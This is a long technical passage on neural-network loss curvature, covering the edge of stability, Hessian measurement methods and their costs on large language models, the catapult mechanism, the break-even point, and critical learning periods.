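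Such a cut in the learning rate can also lower the loss without any new learning. At the edge, the oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss at the centre of the valley. After the cut in this example, each step multiplies x by 1 − 200 × 2/300, or −⅓, so the oscillation and the loss it adds almost vanish within a few steps. The cut therefore explains both the sudden fall in loss and the rise in sharpness, which together look much like the end of a plateau.

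With mini-batches, the way sharpness responds to a change in learning rate also depends on the training before the change. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through training, full-batch sharpness rose but ended below the level it would have reached with the lower rate from the start. When they raised the rate, full-batch sharpness fell, even though it had been below both the old limit and the new one. In *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss and the SGD Step Length*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping it to 0.01. The curvature in the sharpest directions then grew or decayed depending on the length of that first stage.

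During warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate increases, the limit falls instead. Sharpness may be rising at the same time, and when it reaches the limit, the instability can push it back down. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) found that a longer warmup delays this point and makes the reduction in sharpness more gradual. The timing of an early peak in sharpness can therefore depend on the length of the warmup.

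There is some evidence of the same dependence in large language models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, examined checkpoints from the pretraining of Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B. A proxy for sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to decay. They note that nobody has definitively shown that language models follow the edge of stability, since these models train on mini-batches, usually see each text once, and use adaptive optimizers. They also linked the rise to models forgetting more of their earlier abilities during later fine-tuning. But the timing of the rise follows the learning rate schedule, so it is weak evidence of a transition unless it also appears in a run with a constant learning rate.

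### What information remains at the edge?

At the edge of stability, very different networks trained by gradient descent have nearly the same full-batch sharpness if they share a learning rate, so the level of sharpness is almost useless for telling what a network has learned. A transition that would double the sharpness under gradient flow might leave it unchanged under gradient descent, because self-stabilization cancels the increase.

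The strength of sharpening, α, may still help reveal a transition. Since the average of x² must equal 2α/β, a transition that raises α without changing β should enlarge the oscillation, even if average sharpness stays the same. One could also estimate α by training briefly from a checkpoint at a smaller learning rate and measuring how fast sharpness rises. Neither Damian and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues compared α with the timing of a known transition. The negative values that Liao and colleagues found show that α has to be measured near the centre of the oscillation, for example after averaging the parameters over several steps.

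Eigenvalues below the largest one can keep changing for longer. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few also rise and then level off near the stability limit, 2/η. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) studied a small convolutional network in which the top three eigenvalues reached the limit one after another. An eigenvalue below the limit could still respond to a transition, but fewer of the large ones can do so as training continues. The limit never fixes negative eigenvalues in place. Along a direction with curvature −c, each step multiplies a displacement by 1 + ηc, which exceeds 1 at every learning rate. This is another reason to watch the negative eigenvalues at the end of a plateau.

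The gradient norm needs a similar correction. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, describe it as falling during progressive sharpening, spiking and fluctuating wildly when the network reaches the edge, and then becoming smooth. Marion separated the two sources of this signal. If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients on the two sides of the valley, their average squared norm is

¼‖g₊ + g₋‖² + ¼‖g₊ − g₋‖²

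After the two sides are averaged, the first term is the squared gradient at the centre and the second comes from the oscillation. At the edge, the second term dominates. In full-batch training, averaging the gradients of two successive steps should therefore remove most of the optimizer's contribution and leave the part more likely to reflect learning.

Researchers can also model the centre of the oscillation directly. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived equations for the time-averaged path of the parameters, and these equations accurately predicted the long-term course of training. Simulating them takes so much computation that they are practical only for small networks on small datasets, and they become less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy. Marion's Edge Flow tracks the centre, direction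 and size of the oscillation separately. At its coarsest setting, Edge Flow needs about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Unlike the central flow, it reproduces the way sharpness overshoots the limit and then settles. Marion tested it on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and it doesn't yet cover mini-batches or Adam.

The oscillation may still affect learning, even though these models separate it from drift. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, studied the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how similarly any two examples' outputs respond to parameter changes. They tracked its alignment with the labels, which is high when examples with the same label respond alike. During one stretch at the edge of stability, a fully connected network's alignment rose by 0.057 over the 12 steps when sharpness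 fell and dropped by 0.015 over the 36 steps when sharpness rose. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern, gaining 0.021 over 55 steps of falling sharpness and losing 0.010 over 240 steps of rising sharpness.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that, in a two-layer linear network, the phase of falling sharpness helps improve alignment, and found that larger learning rates left networks better aligned at the same loss. A fall in sharpness at the edge of stability can therefore accompany a real change inside the network that the optimizer helps cause. But similar gains in alignment recur over successive cycles, so identifying a particular transition also requires a separate test of what the network can do.

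## How is curvature measured on large models, and what does it cost?

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill roughly 200 million one-terabyte disks. Researchers therefore never build the full matrix. They multiply it by one vector at a time, which they can do without knowing its entries, and estimate its eigenvalues from a series of these products.

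### Hessian-vector products

Let g be the gradient and v a fixed vector with one entry per parameter. The dot product gᵀv is a single number that depends on the parameters, and its gradient is the Hessian-vector product Hv. For example, in the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², setting v = (1, 0) makes gᵀv the slope in a, (ab − 1)b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² and 2ab − 1, which form the first column of the Hessian. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) puts the computation needed for this second differentiation at one backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that computes a gradient.

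In language models, the attention code often prevents the second differentiation. For a text of N tokens, attention computes an N × N table of weights. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that processes the table in small tiles and never writes the whole table to main memory. Automatic differentiation can't differentiate through such a program, so someone has to write a separate program for each further derivative. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, has no such program for second derivatives in any of its fast attention modes. Users have to switch to a slower mode that stores the full tables. For a single attention layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small, this mode ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU at 8,192 tokens.

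Givans and colleagues wrote the missing program, which computes exact second derivatives in two passes over the tiles. In ten complete models, it made second-order steps 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative and allowed texts two to eight times as long. Memory is still a constraint, because the rest of the network also has to store its intermediate results. One second-order step on GPT-2 Small, with four texts of 32,768 tokens each, used about 135 GB of memory.

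Splitting a model's parameters across many GPUs causes a separate problem. The usual software combines gradients across GPUs in a step that automatic differentiation doesn't record, so the gradients can't be differentiated a second time. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) avoided this by putting whole layers on different GPUs and switching FlashAttention off, and estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter model on one eight-GPU machine. But placing layers this way leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment.

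Finite differences avoid both problems:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

θ is the parameter vector and ε is a small step. The formula needs only two ordinary gradients, so the usual attention kernels and parameter splitting work unchanged. With this method, Granziol and Juarev cut the time for a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs from 90 seconds to 22.

If ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors do. In a 160-million-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev saw clear outliers for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 or 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The best ε also depends on the gradient norm, though only through its cube root. Anyone comparing checkpoints before and after a transition should therefore repeat the measurement with several values of ε.

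### Power iteration

The simplest way to find the top eigenvalue is to start with a random vector, multiply it by the Hessian, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Each multiplication stretches the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue more than the other components, so it eventually dominates. The method needs one Hessian-vector product per round and memory for only two vectors.

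Convergence is slow when the largest eigenvalues are close together. If they are 100 and 50, the unwanted component halves relative to the other in every round, but if they are 100 and 95, it takes 45 rounds to shrink tenfold. Eigenvalues this close are common at the edge of stability, where several can gather at the limit.

Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which may be negative. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, uses the Lanczos algorithm instead for this reason. In the large-batch language-model runs described earlier, the rescaled Hessian's eigenvalues of largest magnitude were negative, so power iteration would have returned a negative number instead of the sharpness. Subtracting a suitable multiple of v from each product fixes this, and can also be used to find the most negative eigenvalue.

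### Lanczos quadrature

The Lanczos algorithm uses all the vectors it computes, while power iteration keeps only the last. After each Hessian-vector product, Lanczos removes the parts of the result that lie along the two previous vectors, which leaves a new perpendicular direction. After m products, the coefficients from these steps form an m × m matrix, small enough that its eigenvalues can be computed directly. The largest and smallest of them quickly approach those of the Hessian as m grows.

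Each of the small matrix's other eigenvalues represents a group of Hessian eigenvalues, with a weight that estimates the group's size. Together they approximate the density of the whole spectrum, a method called Lanczos quadrature. Meterez and colleagues found that one random starting vector was enough, because each group averages over so many eigenvalues. Their rule of thumb is that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps therefore resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, and the 1,200 steps they used reached below a millionth. Negative eigenvalues roughly halve the effective number of steps, because the algorithm has to resolve both ends of the spectrum first.

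The main obstacle is memory, because the Lanczos algorithm has to store its earlier vectors to correct for rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, each new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the algorithm then reports "ghost" copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Granziol saw several ghosts within 25 steps and advises stopping before 20, while Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy at around 100 steps. Storing every vector and repeatedly correcting the new ones against them fixes the problem, but for a model of about 170 million parameters, the stored vectors filled 750 GB across 16 GPUs.

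Storing the vectors at half precision halves the memory they need. Granziol and Juarev found that this barely changed their spectra, while Meterez and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy. The two groups used different 16-bit formats, and Meterez and colleagues were trying to resolve far smaller eigenvalues, so half precision may be enough for outlier eigenvalues but not for those in the tail of the spectrum.

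A transition that pushes an eigenvalue beyond the others should be easy to see with Lanczos, but one that moves a few eigenvalues inside the bulk would hardly change the estimated density. Starting Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector gives more weight to the directions the model is about to move in. Meterez and colleagues did this to measure how the gradient is spread over the spectrum, though only at three checkpoints per run.

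### Which data go into the measurement?

Every curvature estimate is an average over a sample of text. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference in the full spectrum between samples of 10 million and 100 million tokens. *Learning Rate Matters* found that about 500 training examples were enough to estimate the top eigenvalue in fine-tuning.

Negative eigenvalues need more care, because small samples exaggerate them. Suppose one batch has curvatures of 3 and −1 along two directions, and another has −1 and 3. Each batch has an eigenvalue of −1, but their average Hessian has curvature 1 in both directions. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the smallest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average no higher than that of the full Hessian, and that the gap can be large. They therefore estimate the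 full Hessian's smallest eigenvalue with a version of power iteration that draws new batches as it runs.

The measured eigenvalues also depend on the source of the text. In a 12-billion-parameter model, Granziol found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the sample of training text grew, but remained on text from a different dataset. The 70-billion-parameter model had eigenvalues as low as −82,000 on Wikipedia text, but its training data are not public, so these values are weak evidence that the model was near a saddle of its own training loss.

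### Trace estimation

Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v, whose entries are each +1 or −1, gives an estimate of the trace. The diagonal entries of the Hessian H always contribute their full values, while the off-diagonal entries get random signs and cancel on average. At a = b = 1, where all four entries of the two-parameter Hessian are 1, vᵀHv is either 4 or 0, and its average is the correct trace of 2.

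Estimating the Hessian's trace with random probes takes one Hessian-vector product per probe and no stored basis. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 probes per estimate, which is enough if many eigenvalues contribute to the trace. If a single outlier makes up most of the trace, one probe is typically off by about 140% of the trace, and the average of 100 probes by about 14%. Small changes between checkpoints could then be noise, unless every checkpoint uses the same probes.

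### Critical sharpness

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid Hessian-vector products altogether. They ask how far the model can move along the optimizer's update direction Δ before the loss exceeds its current value. If η_c is the smallest step size at which this happens, the critical sharpness is 2/η_c. They find it as follows:

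1. Compute the current loss, and the loss after a step of size η₀, which is normally the previous estimate of η_c.
2. If the loss has fallen, double the step size until the loss exceeds its current value. If it has risen, halve the step size until the loss is below that value. Either way, η_c now lies between a lower bound and an upper bound twice as large. The search stops after 40 attempts.
3. Compute the loss at the midpoint, keep the half of the interval that contains the crossing, and repeat until the bounds differ by at most 1/16 of the upper one. This takes four rounds.
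4. Take the midpoint of the final interval as η_c.

For the two-parameter network at a = b = 0.1 and a first guess of 1, doubling the guess gives an interval from 8 to 16. Halving the interval four times narrows it to between 13 and 13.5, and the exact answer is 13.24. Later measurements start from a good guess, so they need only five or six forward passes, which compute the loss but no gradient. The estimate can be off by about 3%, and doubling may skip the first crossing if the loss rises and falls more than once along the way.

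The link to the Hessian comes from approximating the loss by a quadratic function:

L(θ − ηΔ) ≈ L(θ) − ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ

If the curvature ΔᵀHΔ is positive, the loss returns to its starting value at η = 2Δᵀg / ΔᵀHΔ. The critical sharpness is then ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg, which is called the directional sharpness. In plain gradient descent, Δ equals g. If cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, this becomes

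Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

The curvature along the gradient is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient lies entirely along the top eigenvectors. For adaptive optimizers, the same holds for the rescaled Hessian and gradient, though only approximately if the optimizer uses momentum.

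Sharpness and critical sharpness can differ greatly when little of the gradient lies along the top eigenvector. If the Hessian has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and 1% of the squared gradient lies along the first eigenvector, the average eigenvalue weighted by squared gradient is only about 2. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the stability limit. This is probably because the gradient has little component along the top eigenvector until the network starts to oscillate in that direction. The jump therefore probably marks the start of the oscillation, although it looks like a sudden transition.

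The measures also differ when the loss isn't close to quadratic. This happens in the two-parameter network as it leaves the saddle:

| a = b | Curvature along the path | Sharpness | Critical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.577 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| near 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At a = 0.577, critical sharpness is well above the largest eigenvalue because the step reaches a steeper part of the valley. On the plateau, critical sharpness rises tenfold while the two curvatures hardly change. In this phase it is proportional to the gradient norm, which training computes anyway, so it adds no early warning beyond that norm. Adam would remove most of the rise, since it enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients.

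### From small GPT-style models to OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues first compared the measures in GPT-style transformers of about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW. Preconditioned sharpness fell during learning rate warmup, stayed near the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at somewhat lower values, as expected of an average.

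They then applied critical sharpness to the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Its developers pre-trained it on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then "mid-trained" it on 50 billion tokens from a mix with more mathematics, reference works and instructions. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in pre-training, then rose for the rest of it and throughout mid-training.

This shows that progressive sharpening occurs in a model of realistic size, but it isn't evidence of a transition. After a warmup of 2,000 steps, the learning rate fell continually, first to about a fifth of its peak and then, in mid-training, to zero. The stability limit rose as the learning rate fell, so Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to rise as well. The sharpness at any one point is also uncertain, because they measured it with batches about 60 times smaller than those used in training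 and had to reconstruct Adam's running averages, which the developers had not released. They also used different text for measurements before and during mid-training, so a jump in sharpness where mid-training begins could come from the data alone.

During mid-training, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint, after 5 billion tokens. Kalra and colleagues used the jump to choose a task for fine-tuning, but did not check whether critical sharpness changed at the same point, which would be a good test of the measure. Critical sharpness computed on the average loss might miss a change that affects only mathematics. Their "relative critical sharpness" could help, because it measures how far the model can move along an update computed from one dataset before the loss on another rises. They used it to choose how much web text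 to mix into fine-tuning, but it could also be used to follow the loss on a single skill through training.

### Simulating the optimizer

Other tools test stability directly. Cai and colleagues replace the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation, add just enough upward curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue, and run the optimizer on this modified loss at several learning rates. If the simulation diverges at learning rates slightly above the one used in training, training is at the edge of stability. They applied this test to more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters.

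Training was often at the edge of stability, but after a large cut in the learning rate it could leave and not return. The rise in OLMo-2's critical sharpness therefore doesn't show that the model stayed at its limit. Cai and colleagues also found negative curvature throughout pre-training, usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. This weakens the case for using a negative eigenvalue as a sign of a coming transition in language models. If negative eigenvalues are always present, the sign would have to be a change in their size or number.

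At small batch sizes, the simulations of Cai and colleagues stayed stable at every learning rate they tried, so they concluded that such training is not at the edge of stability. But Meterez and colleagues varied the batch size as well as the learning rate, and found that small-batch training is close to an instability caused by noise. Their test runs 25 combinations of settings with 10 random seeds each, and every run uses up to 10% of the training tokens, so testing a single checkpoint can take up to 25 times as many tokens as the original training run.

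### A worked cost example

This example uses a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, with 100 checkpoints to measure. Computing a gradient takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and a forward pass takes about 2. The example assumes that a GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, that each Hessian-vector product uses two gradients, and that measurements use 1 million tokens unless stated otherwise. A vector with one entry per parameter takes 28 GB.

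| Method | Work per checkpoint | Memory for vectors | GPU-hours for 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness during training | 6 forward passes | 28 GB | 6 |
| Lanczos, 10 steps | 20 gradients | 84 GB | 60 |
| Critical sharpness from saved checkpoints | 200 gradients and 600 forward passes on 65,000 tokens | 84 GB | 75 |
| Power iteration, 50 rounds | 100 gradients | 56 GB | 290 |
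| Trace, 100 probes | 200 gradients | 56 GB | 580 |
| Lanczos, 100 steps with stored vectors | 200 gradients | 2.8 TB | 580 |

The third row follows the procedure that Kalra and colleagues used for OLMo-2, which takes 100 steps to rebuild Adam's averages and then makes 100 measurements. Critical sharpness loses most of its advantage in this case, so it is best to measure it during training. Training would take about 117,000 GPU-hours, so even the most compute-intensive method adds only 0.5%. For detailed Lanczos spectra, memory is a tighter limit than compute, since the stored vectors alone would fill 35 GPUs of 80 GB each.

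The spacing of the checkpoints may matter more than the method. If they are evenly spaced, they are 40 billion tokens apart, whereas induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At OLMo-2's batch size of about 4 million tokens, that range corresponds to steps 625 to 1,250, within the 2,000-step warmup. If induction heads form at a similar point in this model, none of the 100 checkpoints would fall within the transition. Measuring critical sharpness every 10 steps during the warmup would take about 12 GPU-hours. Repeating those 2,000 steps with a different warmup would take about 230 more, and would help to show whether a change in curvature follows the learning rate or the formation of induction heads.

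## What do the curvature peaks of early training mark?

Curvature can change drastically in the first steps of training, while the network goes from random outputs to roughly correct ones. A peak in curvature at this stage could be a sign of learning. It could also come from the optimizer, if the random starting weights make the loss too sharp for the learning rate or if sharpness soon rises to the stability limit.

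### Four regimes of sharpness

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, trained several kinds of image classifier with SGD and divided the course of sharpness into four regimes:

1. In the first few steps, loss and sharpness may change drastically.
2. Sharpness then stays nearly constant, at a lower level than at the start.
3. Progressive sharpening begins.
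4. With squared error, sharpness levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With cross-entropy, it peaks and then falls.

The last two regimes take up most of training. What happens in the first depends on c, the learning rate multiplied by the initial sharpness. The stability limit corresponds to c = 2, but Kalra and Barkeshli found much higher thresholds in some convolutional networks:

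| First ten steps | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and sharpness both fall | c below 2.8 | c below 36.8 |
| Loss rises first, sharpness falls | 2.8 to 5.7 | 36.8 to 39.4 |
| Both rise first | 5.7 to 17.1 | 39.4 to 48.5 |
| Loss diverges | above 17.1 | above 48.5 |

Sharpness drops most at values of c above about 2. In the deeper, narrower network, this large drop can happen while the loss falls smoothly, so the loss curve does not show it. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the network's initial output to zero, the threshold at which the loss first rises no longer depended on width or depth. Much of the early drop in sharpness therefore seems to come from undoing large random initial outputs.

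The early drop in sharpness also depends on how the starting weights are scaled. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) trained fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With large starting weights, sharpness fell early and never reached the stability limit, even when the loss dropped below 0.00001. With a scaling rule called maximal update parameterization and a small learning rate, sharpness rose from the start until it reached the limit. Networks can therefore learn the task without an early fall in sharpness.

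### The catapult mechanism

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how training can survive a learning rate that is too large for the initial curvature. They analysed a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and one training example, with input 1 and target 0. Let f be the output and λ the trace of the Hessian, which equals the sharpness once the loss is zero. A step of gradient descent changes them exactly as follows:

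f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a wide network, f²/n is tiny at first, so the curvature λ stays almost constant and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ. If η is below 2/λ, f shrinks and λ hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, f grows until f²/n is no longer negligible. By the second equation, λ then falls because ηλ is below 4, and f shrinks again once λ is small enough. If η is above 4/λ, λ grows along with f and training diverges.

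For example, take n = 1,000, f = 1, λ = 2 and a learning rate of 1.5, which is above the limit of 1:

| Step | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the loss would have fallen almost to zero in one step, and λ would have stayed close to 2. Both runs end with the same function, which outputs zero for every input, but the catapult run's solution is about 15 times flatter. The catapult lowers the curvature by shrinking parts of the weights that contribute nothing to the output.

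In the larger networks that Lewkowycz and colleagues trained with squared error, the catapult took fewer than ten steps, and widely spaced checkpoints would therefore miss it. The highest usable learning rate for ReLU networks was about 12/λ. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) derives a similar effect for linear classifiers with logistic loss, under conditions on how separable the classes are.

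Networks that land in flatter regions sometimes generalize better. A large image classifier reached its best test accuracy at learning rates that cause a catapult. But Lewkowycz and colleagues also trained a smaller convolutional network, keeping the product of learning rate and number of steps the same in every run and then finishing each run at the same low learning rate. Test accuracy was then about the same for all initial learning rates and unrelated to curvature.

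A "catapult" also doesn't always carry the weights into a different valley, though the word suggests that it does. Kalra and Barkeshli found a range of learning rates at which the loss rose during training, but the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the landing point never exceeded its initial value.

### The break-even point

If training starts below the stability limit, sharpness can rise until it gets there. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, modelled this using only the Hessian's top eigenvector. They assumed that:

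- the loss is quadratic along this direction, with a curvature that varies between examples;
- the gradient covariance has the same top eigenvector, and its top eigenvalue is proportional to the sharpness;
- while training is stable along this direction, sharpness rises and the network approaches the minimum;
- when training is unstable, sharpness falls and the network moves away from the minimum.

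For batches of S examples from a training set of N, training is stable along this direction if

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(N − S)/(S(N − 1)) ≤ 1

λ is the sharpness and s² is the variance of the examples' curvatures. The break-even point is the first moment when the left side equals 1. With full batches the second term vanishes, so the network reaches this point at λ = 2/η. Smaller batches lower this threshold. For a large training set with s = 3λ and a learning rate of η = 0.1, the break-even sharpness is 20 for full batches, 18.3 for batches of 100 and 10.5 for batches of 10. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch therefore makes the network reach the break-even point earlier and lowers the highest curvature it reaches.

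Jastrzębski and colleagues tested these predictions on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Learning rate | 2/η | Highest sharpness | Highest eigenvalue of gradient covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211.2 | 3.30 |

The measured sharpness peaks are slightly above 2/η, while the model puts them at or below it. One likely reason is that Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated sharpness on about 5% of the images, and small samples tend to overstate the top eigenvalue. As predicted, training with smaller batches also lowered the peak in total gradient variance, which was 5.6 with batches of 10 and 10.9 with batches of 100, measured with batches of 128 in both cases. Larger learning rates also lowered the covariance peak in a DenseNet classifier trained on ImageNet and in the language model BERT during fine-tuning.

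The Hessian and gradient covariance eigenvalues both peaked at about 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Around the covariance peak, single steps began to raise the training loss, as expected if the step size had become too large. At the same accuracy, the run with the smaller learning rate had a larger covariance eigenvalue, so the height of the peak mostly reflects the optimizer. The timing of the peak is harder to interpret because, under cross-entropy, sharpness also falls as the network becomes more confident, and its confidence depends on learning.

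### Fisher information

Another measure of early curvature uses the model's own predictions instead of the correct labels. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where E averages over the training inputs x and over labels y sampled from the model's predictions. A small parameter change δ alters the predictions by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The trace of F is the average squared gradient norm with sampled labels, so estimating it doesn't require second derivatives.

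For the usual losses, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix plus a term that depends on the model's errors. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the Fisher matrix has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), if one treats the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Hessian has 2ab − 1 in place of ab. The difference is the error, ab − 1, so the two matrices agree at every minimum. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot show the negative curvature found on a plateau. At the saddle a = b = 0, for example, it is zero, while the Hessian has eigenvalues of 1 and −1.

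The Hessian and Fisher traces are equal everywhere in this example. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) found them approximately equal throughout training in image classifiers, in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. Like the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace can differ between networks that compute the same function.

### Critical learning periods

In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early development in which a temporary problem, such as an untreated cataract, does lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs (passes over the data), they switched to the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs.

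If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A second experiment varied when a 40-epoch blur started. The blur did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of rapid learning, and little or none when it started much later. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them.

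The blur also affected the first-layer filters, which stayed smooth in networks that saw sharp images only after the critical period. Networks that saw sharp images from the start developed filters for fine detail.

In training without blur, the Fisher trace rose quickly, then fell as test accuracy levelled off. Its rise and fall closely followed the network's sensitivity to blur. Achille and colleagues interpreted the fall as the network forgetting unnecessary information. This interpretation is related to the disputed claim that training has separate fitting and compression phases. The norm and variance of the ordinary gradient showed no clear trend.

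The network's growing confidence could also explain the fall. For a classifier with two classes, each example contributes p(1 − p) times the squared gradient norm of the logit to the Fisher trace, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A tightening stability limit is a less likely cause, because the standard schedule cut the learning rate by 3% per epoch, which raises the limit.

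### Is the harm permanent?

That schedule may also explain much of the lasting harm. By epoch 100 the learning rate has fallen to about 5% of its initial value, so a network that has seen only blurred images until then must relearn with very small steps. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the blur experiment and then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images returned. This almost closed the accuracy gap. In a related experiment, where the network first trained on only 1,000 images, the reset closed it completely.

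Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, and concluded that learning rate decay was not the cause. But the constant rate was only 0.001, while their main experiment started at 0.05. The two results are compatible if a low learning rate makes early features hard to replace, whether or not the rate was higher before.

Theory shows that a critical period doesn't require a stability limit. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a linear network with two parallel pathways whose outputs are summed. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other pathway learned every mode. Blocking it in the middle of training affected only the modes not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect. SGD with a constant learning rate closely followed gradient flow, which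 has no stability limit.

In this model, each mode in effect has its own critical period, which ends when the network has learned that mode. This links critical periods to the saddle-to-saddle transitions described earlier. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) argues that the effect comes from an artificial defect in one half of the network, which the other half compensates for. The combined output can indeed end up the same with or without the defect. But Kleinman and colleagues also trained linear networks to fill in missing entries of a matrix, and in those experiments pretraining on some tasks worsened later generalization.

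*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work placed critical periods early in training without identifying the exact epoch, and proposes using an estimate of generalization to find them. An epoch identified this way would be more useful for testing curvature statistics than one based on the Fisher trace itself.

### Lowering the peak on purpose

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the peak in the Fisher trace affects the final network. Learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one produced a high early peak and lower test accuracy. They then added a penalty on the Fisher trace to the loss. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 76.9% at the best learning rate, 71.3% at the small learning rate, and 79.7% at the small learning rate with the penalty. The penalty made up for the lost accuracy only when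 they applied it early in training.

When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the penalty also slowed the memorization of wrong labels more than the learning of correct ones, and raised one network's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. So a peak can have lasting effects even when its height depends on the optimizer, though the improvement is hard to attribute to the lower peak alone because the penalty acts on gradients throughout the network. Other gradient penalties also lowered the peak but didn't fully close the accuracy gap.

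### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Zhou and colleagues dated an early transition without using curvature. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on the same mini-batches, and at some step made a change of size 10⁻⁷ to one copy's parameters. In the image classifier VGG-16, a change before about step 2,500 could leave the copies in separate loss valleys, with different predictions on many test images. Later changes had far less effect. In ResNet-20, the transition came between about steps 100 and 500.

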